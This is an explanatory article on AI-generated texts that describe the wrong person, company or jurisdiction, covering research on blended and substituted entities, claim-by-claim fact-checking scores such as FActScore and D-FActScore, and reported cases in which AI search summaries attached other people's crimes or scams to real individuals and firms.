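# When AI-Generated Text Is Consistent but Describes the Wrong Thing

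## What it means for a text to describe the wrong thing

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write biographies, company profiles, legal summaries and long research reports on request. Researchers call many of the models' mistakes "hallucinations" and mostly look for them one statement at a time, such as a wrong date or a court case that never took place. A text can also be wrong as a whole because it describes a different person, company, document or field from the one the user asked about, even if every sentence is true and no two sentences conflict.

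Chiang and Lee (2024) describe a real example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They gave Llama-13b-chat, an open model from Meta, a few Wikipedia passages and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. Wikipedia has pages on two men of that name, a swimmer and a figure from American football. The model wrote about a single Dick Hanley who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The swimmer's page confirms the birth year and the football figure's page confirms the death year, so a fact-checker using Wikipedia would accept both, even though the years belong to different men. AI products in everyday use have made the same kind of mistake.

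### The frame, and three ways to get it wrong

The *frame* of a text is the person, organisation, document or event that the text as a whole is about, together with the field or jurisdiction. A *frame-level error* is an error in the frame itself rather than in a detail within a correct frame. A frame is wrong when it does not match the *intended referent*, which is the subject set by the request or the source document.

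A request does not always establish an intended referent. "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, as *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) notes, and different names can refer to the same thing, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" do for one team. In *AmbigDocs*, Lee, Ye and Choi (2024) point out that a web search for the date of "ACL 2024" brings up both the Austin City Limits music festival and the conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. If a model gives the festival's dates without saying which ACL it means, they call the reply an "ambiguous answer". The reply is unhelpful, but it does not miss the intended referent if nothing in the conversation establishes one. If the user has already mentioned submitting a paper, the same reply is a frame-level error.

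The error takes three forms. In a *substitution*, the whole text describes a single thing other than the intended one. In a *blend*, the text presents facts about several things as facts about one, as with Hanley. *Wrong-domain text* treats a term or question as belonging to the wrong field, sense, jurisdiction or version. For example, a tenant in Scotland asks about notice periods and gets a careful account of English law.

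A text that describes several people with the same name is not a blend if it keeps them apart. One of the outputs that Chiang and Lee collected describes a Joseph F. Smith who led the Mormon church and then, separately, a Joseph F. Smith who represented Pennsylvania in Congress. Their test compares the number of real people the facts belong to with the number of people a reader with no prior knowledge would think the text describes. Both numbers are two for the Smith text, but in the Hanley text the facts belong to two people and the reader would think there was only one.

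### Norden Pumps, an invented example

Both firms in this example are inventions. A user asks a model for a report on Norden Pumps of Aarhus, in Denmark. A different Norden Pumps exists in Leeds, in England. The two have different registration numbers, and a registration number is an *identity key*, a detail that separates things sharing a name. The model's report contains ten claims, and it might come out in any of these ways:

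1. Nine claims are right and one date is wrong.
2. All ten claims are true only of the Leeds firm.
3. Four claims are true only of the Aarhus firm and six only of the Leeds firm.

The report with the wrong date has no frame-level error, and a reader who corrects the date has a sound report. The Leeds report is a substitution, and the mixed report is a blend. The word "only" matters because a claim like "Norden Pumps sells pumps" is true of both companies, so it doesn't show which one a report describes. Wrong-domain text could appear even in a report about the right company, if the user had asked which accounts the Aarhus firm must file and the model had answered with British filing rules.

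Most people would readily choose the report with the wrong date over the other two, but a *claim-by-claim checker* can give the Leeds report a higher score. This kind of checker splits a text into *atomic facts*, short statements that each carry one piece of information, then verifies each one separately and averages the results.

### Errors that look similar

A wrong detail is the easiest error to distinguish from describing the wrong thing. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) defines an "entity error" as one that can be corrected by changing one named thing in the sentence. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Berlin" becomes correct if "Berlin" is changed to "Paris". The Leeds report almost meets this definition, because changing "Aarhus" to "Leeds" in its title would make all ten claims correct. But the user would still have no report on the company in Aarhus.

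When a model invents a fact, nothing in the world matches the description. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model describing the unique collections of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist. A substitution describes something real. A blend falls between the two, because every fact in it is real but no single thing has all of them.

A report contradicts itself if it dates the Aarhus firm's opening to 1968 on one page and 1974 on another. *Consistency checks* look for such contradictions by comparing parts of a text, or repeated answers to the same question, without consulting an outside source. *HAD* (2025) classifies contradiction within the output, contradiction with the input and fabricated entities separately. A blend may contradict itself, for example if the mixed report puts the head office in two cities, but it need not. Nothing about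 a substitution makes a self-contradiction particularly likely.

Finally, an answer can be off topic, as when the user asks about Norden Pumps and gets an essay on how centrifugal pumps work. This error is easy to see, whereas the Leeds report looks like a company report and even has the right name at the top. Some errors of both kinds fall into a wider category that Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call "intent hallucination", in which a model omits or misinterprets part of a request, whether or not its answer is accurate. In one of their examples, GPT-4o was asked for three Spanish explorers who sailed round the world and named Magellan, who was Portuguese by birth. The Leeds report would qualify because the model dropped the words "of Aarhus". A poem with more words in a line than the user requested would also qualify, although that error has nothing to do with frames.

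### True of the world, or true to the source

A text has *factuality* if it is true of the world, and *faithfulness* if it is true to its source. The two often occur together, but researchers on automatic summarization had to distinguish them. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separated "intrinsic" hallucinations, which misrepresent information in the source document, from "extrinsic" ones, which add information that cannot be inferred from it. Over 90% of the additions were wrong. The rest were true, and *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) named such additions "factual hallucinations".

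Bang and colleagues use questions about the Olympics to show the difference between agreeing with a source and being true. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games. By late 2024 that answer is false, but it agrees with the training data. Another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. When asked where the Games took place according to the document, it answers Paris, which is true but doesn't match the document.

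A frame-level error can violate either factuality or faithfulness while the other still holds. Suppose a user gives the model the annual report of Norden Pumps of Aarhus and asks for a summary, and the model writes ten true sentences about Norden Pumps of Leeds, naming Leeds openly. The summary is factual but not faithful to the annual report. The reverse can happen with *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search supplies documents and the model writes from them. If the search returns the Leeds firm's documents and the model summarises them accurately under the heading "Norden Pumps of Aarhus", every sentence is faithful to the documents, but the summary is false of the company in its heading. Checking the summary against those documents would not reveal the error, because the search retrieved the wrong firm's documents.

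The claims in the Leeds report, such as "Norden Pumps employs sixty people," are neither true nor false until someone decides which Norden Pumps they are about. *Decontextualization* means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it alone. This requires settling which company is meant, usually by adding the missing identification to the claim. The report's ten claims are true if the added words are "of Leeds" and false if they are "of Aarhus."

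### A term without a settled name

"Frame-level error" is not an established term. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus even on what the broader term, "hallucination", means. It reviewed papers with that word in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

Chiang and Lee call the narrower problem *entity ambiguity*, though strictly this term describes the cause (several people or things share a name) rather than the resulting mistake. Lee and colleagues call a blend a "merged answer". *Conflation* is common where the task is to decide whether two records concern the same person. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), on historical figures of the Mongol world, uses it for cases where a model wrongly judges two people to be the same. In ten of these cases, the model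 Qwen3-8B told two people apart from context alone but merged them when their names were included. *Incorrect coreference* is a related error in which a word such as "he" or "they" refers to the wrong thing or to nothing clear. Chiang and Lee distinguish it from their own problem, which comes from ambiguous names rather than ambiguous pronouns. These terms all concern the identity of people and things. They don't cover the case of the Scottish tenant and the English law, which is one reason to use a broader term.

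Minsky (1974), in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, used "frame" for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party. Its slots are already filled with default values, so choosing a frame brings in many details that nobody has observed. If the frame cannot be made to fit, the system replaces it with another. For the linguist Fillmore (1982), in *Frame Semantics*, a frame was a system of concepts in which understanding any one requires understanding the whole structure. His later paper *Lexicography and Ethnographic Semantics* gives the example of "ego", which a dictionary labels "Psychoanal." to send the reader to Freud's theory; following the wrong label produces wrong-domain text. Minsky and Fillmore both had kinds of situation in mind, but a frame in the sense of "frame-level error" also includes the particular subject, such as one specific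 company.

One existing use of the word "frame" can cause confusion. In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) sort the factual errors in machine-written summaries into seven categories on three levels, the first of which is the "semantic frame error". They take the phrase from Fillmore's tradition, where a frame can be as small as one event with its participants, so their semantic frame errors occur within a single statement. Their examples all start from a news text about the US Food and Drug Administration, which approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the outbreak.

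| Level in FRANK | Category | Example of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic frame | Relation | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019 |
| Semantic frame | Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 |
| Semantic frame | Circumstance | The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2014 |
| Discourse | Coreference | "They say…", with nobody for "they" to refer to |
| Discourse | Discourse link | Human trials come before the sequencing of the virus, in the wrong order |
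| Verifiability | Out of article | China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions |
| Verifiability | Grammatical | A sentence too broken to have a meaning |

### Is this a separate class of error?

The best argument against treating these texts as a separate class of error also comes from the FRANK table. Writing "COVID-19 vaccine" for "Ebola vaccine" is an entity error. Making that error in ten consecutive sentences produces a substitution, which looks like the same error repeated ten times. Pagnoni and colleagues had people annotate 2,250 summaries, and only about 1% of the errors fell outside the seven categories, which left little for a new class to explain. The mechanism may also be the same. *Binding* is how a language model represents which attribute belongs to which entity, and a blend could simply be binding that fails several times in one text. The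 border between a wrong detail and a small blend is also unclear. If nine claims fit the Aarhus firm and one fits only the Leeds firm, the text is already a blend by Chiang and Lee's count of people, but many editors would call it a slip.

The 1% deserves less weight than it seems to. The summaries were about three sentences long in one of the two collections and one sentence long in the other, each came from a single article, and the annotators labelled them sentence by sentence. They would probably have labelled a summary about the wrong company as a string of entity errors.

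One reason to treat these errors as a separate class is that they depend on each other. In the report with the wrong date, a reader who finds the error learns nothing about the other nine claims. In the Leeds report, one choice makes all ten claims wrong, so a reader who discovers that one of them is about Leeds has good reason to distrust the rest. Something similar can happen in deep research agents, systems that plan a search, read what it returns and write a report. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the category "propagation" for steps that look sensible but rest on an earlier hallucination. Propagation was rare in their tests, at under 2% of steps in each of the five agents where they measured it, even on questions chosen to provoke errors. But they counted research steps, not claims in the finished report, where one early mix-up about a name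 could affect every page.

The remedy also differs, and this is the stronger argument. A wrong date can simply be corrected, but the Leeds report needs re-identification, which means establishing which company the user meant and then rewriting the report. Establishing the company may take *entity linking*, which matches a name to one specific entry in a reference source. Correcting the report claim by claim makes it worse along the way. An editor who replaces four of the ten claims with facts about Aarhus and then stops turns a substitution into a blend, like the mixed report, and makes the error harder to recognise.

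The objection may well be right about where these errors come from, but they can form a separate class without having a separate cause. They belong in their own class because a checker has to ask what the text is about before asking whether its sentences are true.

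## Reported cases from AI systems in use

Most documented cases are complaints and lawsuits about damaged reputations, because an error of this kind usually becomes public only when it hurts someone who can object. Several concern AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates and places above its ordinary search results.

### Two Munich publishers and other firms' invoices

Verlagshaus24 is a German online shop for books and magazines. Google's search box suggests adding "Betrugsmasche", the German for "scam", to its name, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains in *KI Flash* (2026). On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and described Verlagshaus24 as known for dubious business practices. It listed the supposed scam's features: customers ended up in paid subscriptions without knowing it, digital content stayed locked after payment, nobody answered the phone,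 and the firm kept changing its name to make itself hard to trace. It ended with advice not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely careful.

Six days later, the same kind of search produced a different text with the same general message. This one gave the shop a second name, "Medienverlag24", and described bills for "Premium Gold packages" that arrived after phone calls many recipients could not remember.

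The shop belongs to a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints. The house went to court together with a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. The judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces both overviews and traces part of their content to its source. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning article, and the story about phone calls and bills evidently came from it. But the article never mentions the publishers. None of the linked pages connected them with Medienverlag24 or the other company the overviews named, and the publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed.

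The overviews combined much more serious accusations against other sellers with ordinary complaints, some of which may really have been about Verlagshaus24. Google showed the court, LG München I, customer reviews of the shop that described unfriendly service and subscriptions that people had paid for but not received, along with forum posts about unjustified payment reminders. The court replied that unhappy customers are not the same as customers tricked into a subscription, and that anonymous reviews did not prove even the milder complaints.

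Both texts also made the mix-up explicit by listing the other companies as trading names of Verlagshaus24. A fact-checker who checked only that claim would have found the error. The biography of Dick Hanley contained no such explicit statement.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not handle complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The overviews later changed, and new ones included a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm of a similar name. Google attributed the change to a machine-learning revision and argued that the matter was closed. The court disagreed because the old statements could still reappear.

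On 28 May 2026, LG München I granted an injunction against most of the statements. Google had argued that it only displayed other people's information, that it couldn't know whether the publishers had dealings with the other firms, and that users could check the links themselves. The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements, mainly because they contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The judges reasoned that a reader who gets a complete answer has no particular reason to check it, while Google could at least have compared its text with the underlying pages.

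That comparison would have worked here only if it covered names as well as accusations. The cited article appears to mention the "Premium Gold" bills, so checking that detail alone would have found support for it. But there was no sign that the article was about Verlagshaus24.

The ruling is provisional, and its findings of fact are weaker than a full trial's. The court treated the connection between the firms as untrue because the publishers had sworn that it was and Google had offered nothing specific in reply. It declined to ban the statement that the shop worked with a debt-collection company, because the publishers had not shown that to be false. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google spoke of "specific and narrow errors" and planned to appeal. An injunction of this type takes effect before any appeal is decided.

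German courts have reached different outcomes. Four days after the Munich judgment, the Regional Court Berlin II ruled for Google in a trademark dispute about AI Overviews that named cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. SKW Schwarz note that the facts differed, because every statement in the Berlin overview had a link to a search result that supported it. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, nevertheless counts two German courts that treat AI answers as the platform's own speech. The second cannot be the Berlin court, but it may be the court in Hamburg, whose decision on a chatbot's fabrication Vetrugno (2026) lists among the related rulings in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* If so, only the Munich case is about a mix-up of companies, because the Hamburg case concerns an invented fact.

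### A musician with another man's convictions

Ashley MacIsaac is a Canadian fiddler who has won three Juno awards. According to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*, a Google AI Overview of his life and career falsely stated that he had been convicted of sexually assaulting a woman, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. MacIsaac said the claims came from reports about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If so, the overview combined MacIsaac's career with the other man's criminal record.

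A Canadian musician who sued Google for defamation over AI-generated text learned of the text because other people had read it first. The Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia, which was due to host him in December 2025, cancelled his concert. The OECD's *Canadian Musician Sues Google Over AI-Generated Defamation*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records both the cancellation and fears for his safety.

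MacIsaac sued Google for 1.5 million Canadian dollars in February 2026. The suit was discontinued in July, so no court has ruled on what the overview contained, where the convictions came from or who was responsible. The cancellation is still the clearest evidence in any of these cases that readers believed such a text, because the organisers acted on the overview.

### People confused with the criminals in their own stories

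The Munich shop and the fiddler each had a name similar to somebody else's, but this kind of error can also occur without that similarity. In 2024 Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had spent years reporting on criminal trials, typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how it presented his articles. It described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. These were the crimes of people whose trials he had covered, as Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts.

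The false description of Bernklau was also a blend, drawn from several defendants. His name appeared above the crimes in each article, which was apparently enough for the model to attribute them to him. An identity key such as a birth date would have separated the two MacIsaacs, but it is less help here because the model presented Bernklau, who wrote the articles, as the accused, without confusing him with anyone of the same name.

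James Keene's lawsuit against Google may involve the same mechanism. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the complaint, whose claims have not been proved in court. According to Keene, AI Overviews in May 2025 described him as serving life without parole, citing Wikipedia, and later as serving life for the murders of three women. He says the Wikipedia article contained no such claims. When asked about his net worth, Google allegedly replied that the name referred to a criminal and not to a celebrity. In June 2026 another overview described him as serving his life sentence in Butner, North Carolina.

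The details fit a different man in the same story. *Black Bird* is about how Keene, while in prison himself, was sent to win the confidence of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer serving life for a kidnapping, and Hall's prison is in Butner. This match is an inference, not a finding of the court. If it is right, the error was a mix-up of two people in one story, much like the one in Bernklau's case. The complaint quotes only single sentences, so we can't tell whether the whole text described Hall under Keene's name (a substitution) or combined the two lives (a blend).

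Later in the complaint, Keene alleges a different kind of error. He says that in September 2026 one overview called him a former drug "kingpin" and another stated that he received a ten-year sentence in 1996 for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. He objects that he was never a kingpin and was never charged with a weapons offence. If he is right, these are wrong details in a text about the right man. One lawsuit can therefore involve both kinds of error, and defamation law does not need to separate them, since either can damage a reputation.

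Keene says he complained to Google three times in May and June 2025 and received a private apology for an "unknown error". In the first round of the case, Google argued that AI Overviews were starting points for research and carried a warning about mistakes. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed because the parties disagreed about whether the warning had appeared. Keene filed the amended complaint on 14 October.

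### A lawsuit that never existed

*Walters v. OpenAI* concerned a false summary of a legal complaint. In 2023 Fred Riehl, who edits a website about firearms, gave ChatGPT a link to the complaint and asked for a summary. In the real complaint, the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, challenged the attorney general of Washington State. ChatGPT instead described a suit in which the foundation's founder accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling its money. Walters had no part in the real case. Riehl was suspicious, soon established that the summary was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company. The court's reasons included that ChatGPT's warnings would have kept a reasonable reader in Riehl's position from taking the summary as fact, and that Riehl himself had not believed it.

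ChatGPT's summary described an invented embezzlement suit against Walters, involving real people and a real organisation, instead of the intended lawsuit. This was not a substitution, in which the summary would have described another real lawsuit. The difference matters for detection because a search of court records would have found no such suit against Walters, whereas a summary of another real lawsuit would have matched a real file.

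### What incidents can establish

These cases show that widely used products make frame-level errors and that these errors can cause damage. They are weaker evidence that readers believe such errors. MacIsaac's organisers did, but Riehl did not, and Bernklau found the error himself. The Munich judges assumed that readers would trust a self-contained answer, and did not have to identify any customer who had stayed away.

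Reported incidents undercount these errors, so they cannot be used to estimate a rate. The person who notices an error is usually the subject of the text, who already knows the truth. A stranger reading about a musician, or a buyer who asks for a report on a pump manufacturer, lacks that knowledge. The error must also be serious enough to justify a complaint, and few people hire a lawyer because a chatbot credited them with somebody else's prize. The less serious cases that become public tend to involve people with an audience, since someone less well known might tell only their family. The American humorist Dave Barry, for example, wrote in 2025 that an AI Overview had reported his death, apparently because another Dave Barry, an activist in Boston, had died the year before.

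The same filter explains why blends are common among reported cases and clear substitutions are hard to find. In a blend, the subject sees his own career with a stranger's crimes attached and has an obvious reason to complain. If the text is wholly about someone else, he may take it for an ordinary search result about a namesake. The reported cases therefore don't show which error is more common overall.

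Mike Caulfield, who writes about fact-checking, argues that conflation is a much more common AI error than hallucination in the original sense of the word. The cases here are not enough to tell whether he is right, because nobody knows how many searches about people and companies gave correct answers, or how many gave errors that no one noticed.

General accuracy figures don't show how often AI systems confuse one person with another. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 searches built from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. According to JetStream Security, 85% of answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. But a short question with one right answer gives a model little opportunity to merge two people's lives, and the overall figure doesn't distinguish answers about the wrong person from answers with a wrong date. Among the accurate answers, the share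 that the cited sources did not properly support rose from 37% to 56%. This is relevant to the Munich case, where the judges treated a missing link between text and source as the sign of a statement that Google had made up. That may be legally sound, but it would be close to useless for detecting errors, because more than half of the correct answers would lack that link too.

Screenshots also leave the cause uncertain. In the Munich case, the cited article shows that the search retrieved a page about another company, but it doesn't show why the model connected that page to Verlagshaus24. By the time of the hearing, the overview had changed, and nobody could repeat the original search under the same conditions. Measuring how often a system confuses two things requires choosing the names and questions before knowing which answers will be wrong.

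## How claim-by-claim scores pass a text about the wrong thing

Measuring frame-level errors also requires a score that drops when a text describes the wrong thing. Most automatic scores for long texts come from claim-by-claim checkers. Whether such a score drops depends on where the checker looks for evidence, and the formula and program for the best-known of these scores differ on where that evidence comes from.

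### Split, retrieve, verify, average

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, wanted to grade long texts more finely than "true" or "false". Even a single sentence was often too coarse a unit. ChatGPT's sentences carried 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. Their score takes four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into atomic facts. A sentence about an actor's debut in *The Moon is the Sun's Dream* (1992), for example, yields separate facts about the debut, about the title being a film and about the film's year.
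2. For each atomic fact, a search program retrieves five passages from a trusted source, usually Wikipedia.
3. A second language model reads the passages, then the fact, then the question "True or False?"
4. The score is the share of facts that the second model marks as true.

In symbols, let $y$ be the text, $A_y$ the list of its atomic facts and $C$ the trusted source. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the source supports the fact and as 0 if it does not:

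$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

A language model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over all the prompts it answers. The method does not depend on which models do the splitting and verifying. In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) replaced the original commercial models with freely available ones, and the ranking of ten language models did not change.

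The formula contains a text, its facts and a source, but not the person or company that the user asked about. Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact has the same weight, and statements in the source do not conflict or overlap. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these meet the assumptions fairly well.

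Shared names weaken all three assumptions. Wikipedia's statements about "Dick Hanley" conflict unless someone separates the swimmer from the football figure. Among the human fact-checkers, 5% of disagreements over a fact arose because two people had nearly the same name, such as Carlos Alfonso and Carlos J. Alfonso. Equal weight is also a problem, because a false statement of identity lowers the score no more than a wrong telephone number does. In the Munich case, the claim that Verlagshaus24 also traded as Medienverlag24 would have counted as one fact among many, although several of the accusations depended on it.

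### Other scores with the same assumption

Averaging the results assumes that a text is true if its claims are true. Chiang and Lee identify this assumption in both FActScore and citation recall. Citation recall is the share of sentences that have at least one citation and are supported by the documents they cite. An entailment model, which judges whether one passage implies another, can check the support. A sentence about the Leeds firm that correctly cites that firm's accounts therefore passes, whichever firm the user wanted. This follows from the definition, but the biographies that Chiang and Lee collected did not show it, because their citation recall was too low for a text to look well supported.

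Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) explain in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* that SummaC and AlignScore compare a text with a source one sentence at a time. How likely they are to pass the mixed report depends on the source. If the source is the Aarhus firm's annual report, sentences about Leeds should fail. If it is a set of search results on both firms, there can be support for every sentence somewhere in the results.

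Zheng and colleagues also count SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) among the methods that split a text, verify the pieces and combine the results. SAFE adds a step that rewrites each claim to stand alone, called decontextualization. This could help with shared names, depending on what the rewriting adds.

The assumption can fail even when nobody has mixed up two names. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. If the outing is told first, it looks like the cause of the violence, although each event did happen. They built a test from stories reordered in this way, and FActScore, SummaC and AlignScore did little better than chance on it. Chiang and Lee give a simpler example, a sentence that says Tokyo has about 14 million people *because* Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the mountain's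 height doesn't explain the city's population. In both examples the error is in how the claims are related, and that relation is lost when a checker splits the text into separate claims.

### True of something, or all true of one thing

With frame-level errors, the missing relation is that the claims should all concern the same subject, and the right one. The problem is one of quantifiers, the logical terms "every" and "some". Every guest in a hotel has a room, but it doesn't follow that there is one room in which every guest sleeps. Write $T(a,e)$ for "claim $a$ is true of $e$", where $e$ can be a person, a company or a jurisdiction, and write $r$ for the intended referent. A text can then meet three conditions of increasing strength:

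- $\forall a\, \exists e\; T(a,e)$: every claim is true of something.
- $\exists e\, \forall a\; T(a,e)$: there is one thing of which every claim is true.
- $\forall a\; T(a,r)$: every claim is true of the intended referent.

A perfect FActScore against the whole of Wikipedia shows only that each claim is true of something, but the reader needs every claim to be true of the intended referent. A stricter test would require all the claims to be true of the same thing. A blend would fail that test, but a substitution would pass it, because its claims all fit one thing, even though it is the wrong one. The answer given to the Scottish tenant is a substitution, since everything in it is true of English law.

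Chiang and Lee show that a claim checked on its own loses the information about whom the text describes. A checker that receives only the sentence "Dick Hanley passed away on December 16, 1970" has to give the same verdict whether it comes from a biography of the football figure or of the swimmer. Even a perfect verifier with access to both men's pages would find support for the sentence, so the checker also has to be given the subject of the biography.

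### Grouping the claims by apparent subject

Chiang and Lee's own score, D-FActScore (the D stands for "Disambig"), adds that information in two steps. It first sorts the atomic facts into groups. Two facts belong to the same group if a reader with no outside knowledge would take them to be about the same individual. It then links each group to one entity in the source and verifies the whole group against that entity alone. If the text has $N$ groups $A_{y,1}, \dots, A_{y,N}$, and $C_i^*$ is the part of the source about the entity linked to group $i$, then:

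$$\text{D-FS}(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,C_i^* \text{ supports } a\,]$$

In the automatic version, GPT-3.5 does the splitting and the grouping. The program then chooses the entity $e_i^*$ whose page supports the largest share of the group:

$$e_i^* = \arg\max_{e} \frac{1}{|A_{y,i}|} \sum_{a \in A_{y,i}} \mathbb{1}[\,e \text{ supports } a\,]$$

Trying every Wikipedia page would take too long, so the program considers only the entities in the five passages that the search retrieved for the biography.

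One generated text introduces John Hemming, a British explorer born in 1935, and ends by giving him a degree in physics from Magdalen College, Oxford. It reads as a biography of one man, but its facts come from three people named John Hemming. FActScore gives the text 100% because each fact has support somewhere, while D-FActScore gives it 71%.

D-FActScore can't detect a substitution, because its formula doesn't compare the entity a text describes with the one in the request. When a text appears to be about one subject, all its facts form one group, and the score is the largest share of them that any one entity supports. A blend scores below 100% because no single entity supports all its facts, but a substitution scores 100% because the entity it actually describes does.

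This was a reasonable choice for Chiang and Lee's purpose. They gave the models only names, each shared by 4.6 Wikipedia entries on average, and had no particular person in mind, so an accurate biography of any one person with that name was a fair answer. The same choice leaves a gap when the user has said which person or company they mean.

### Scores for the three Norden Pumps reports

The three Norden Pumps reports from the first section show how far the methods can differ. Suppose that the source covers both firms, that the checker makes no mistakes, that each report reads as an account of one company, and that the wrong date is true of neither firm. The reports then get these scores, in percent:

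| Report | Each claim against an open source | Grouped, against the best match | Against the requested firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right firm, one wrong date | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| All ten claims true only of Leeds | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Four claims true only of Aarhus, six only of Leeds | 100 | 60 | 40 |

Scoring each claim against an open source ranks both the Leeds report and the mixed report above the only report a buyer could use. This scoring can also miss the wrong date. If that date happened to be right for the Leeds firm, the usable report would score 100 as well.

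Averaging over many reports makes the effect harder to see. A model that writes twenty reports on the right firms, each with one wrong date in ten claims, averages 90. A model that writes nineteen such reports and one about the wrong firm, which scores 100, averages 90.5 and so appears slightly better. Scored against the requested firms, the second model would average 85.5, but a few more small mistakes could also produce that average. Anyone using these scores to look for frame-level errors needs the result for each text as well as the average.

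Grouping lowers the mixed report's score to 60, but that score checks the report against the wrong firm. Six claims fit Leeds and four fit Aarhus, so the program links the report to Leeds and marks the four Aarhus claims as errors. An editor who trusted these marks would replace the only claims about Aarhus, the firm the user asked for. The grouped score would then rise from 60 to 100, while the score against Aarhus would fall from 40 to 0. D-FActScore is therefore good evidence that a text mixes several subjects, but a poor guide to which claims to keep.

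### Adding the missing identification to each claim

Another approach keeps the average but rewrites the claims. This rewriting, called decontextualization, could restore the context that splitting removed. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) ask how much context to add. Their example is a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, which claims that "she" was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because evidence about another Ann Jansson can make the claim look true. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" shows which woman the claim is about. If the rewriter also added that she was born on 6 May 1957 and played for Hammarby IF, the checker would have to confirm those details too, and many documents about her leave them out.

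Gunjal and Durrett set two criteria for rewriting a claim. *Decontextuality* requires that the rewritten claim, read alone, means what the original meant in its context. *Minimality* requires choosing, from the versions that meet the first criterion, the one that the most documents fully support. They use the term *molecular fact* for a claim that meets both criteria, in contrast to a fact that is "too atomic".

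Adding too much detail to a claim can lead a checker to reject correct information. In one test, "The album was released in 2018" became a claim that the "Blackpink in Your Area" compilation album was released in 2018. A document that confirms the year but doesn't call the album a compilation no longer supports the whole claim. The checker then rejects the claim, and an editor may look for an error in a correct date.

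Gunjal and Durrett's method uses GPT-4 Turbo in two stages. The model first identifies the claim's subject and judges, from its training, whether several people or things share the name. For Charles Osgood, it might propose profession or birth year to tell them apart, while Julius Robert Oppenheimer needs no extra detail. The model then rewrites the claim, using the proposed kind of detail and the generated text as context. On Chiang and Lee's biographies, every kind of rewriting that Gunjal and Durrett tested led to more accurate verdicts than bare atomic facts. This included SAFE's rewriting, even though people who checked a sample of 25 of its rewritten claims found 19 still ambiguous.

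Rewriting can expose a blend if every claim gets the same description. For example, neither man's page supports "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970." Rewriting is much less reliable against a substitution, because the description comes from the text being tested. Suppose the Leeds report never names a city but says that the firm began in a railway workshop, which is true only of the Leeds firm. A rewriter looking for a distinguishing detail might add "which began in a railway workshop" to the other nine claims. All ten claims would then be true and clearly about the Leeds firm, even though that is the wrong firm.

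If the heading "Norden Pumps of Aarhus" counts as part of the text, the rewriter might choose "of Aarhus" instead, and all ten claims would come out false. That one choice of words would move the score from 100 to 0. Taking the description from the user's request would settle which one to use. Gunjal and Durrett's definition allows this, because it interprets a claim in the context of both the prompt and the response, but the second stage of their method draws its context from the response. The definition also gives no rule for cases where the prompt and the response point to different things, as they do in every substitution.

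### Checking against the requested subject's own page

FActScore as Min and colleagues computed it is less vulnerable to substitutions than its formula suggests. They explain in an appendix that they retrieved passages only from the Wikipedia page of the person named in the prompt. Even an accurate biography of a namesake would find little support there. Chiang and Lee's annotators followed the formula instead and accepted support from any Wikipedia page. The 100% score for the Hanley biography is therefore a fair criticism of the formula, but the original program should have scored it lower, because neither man's page contains both men's dates.

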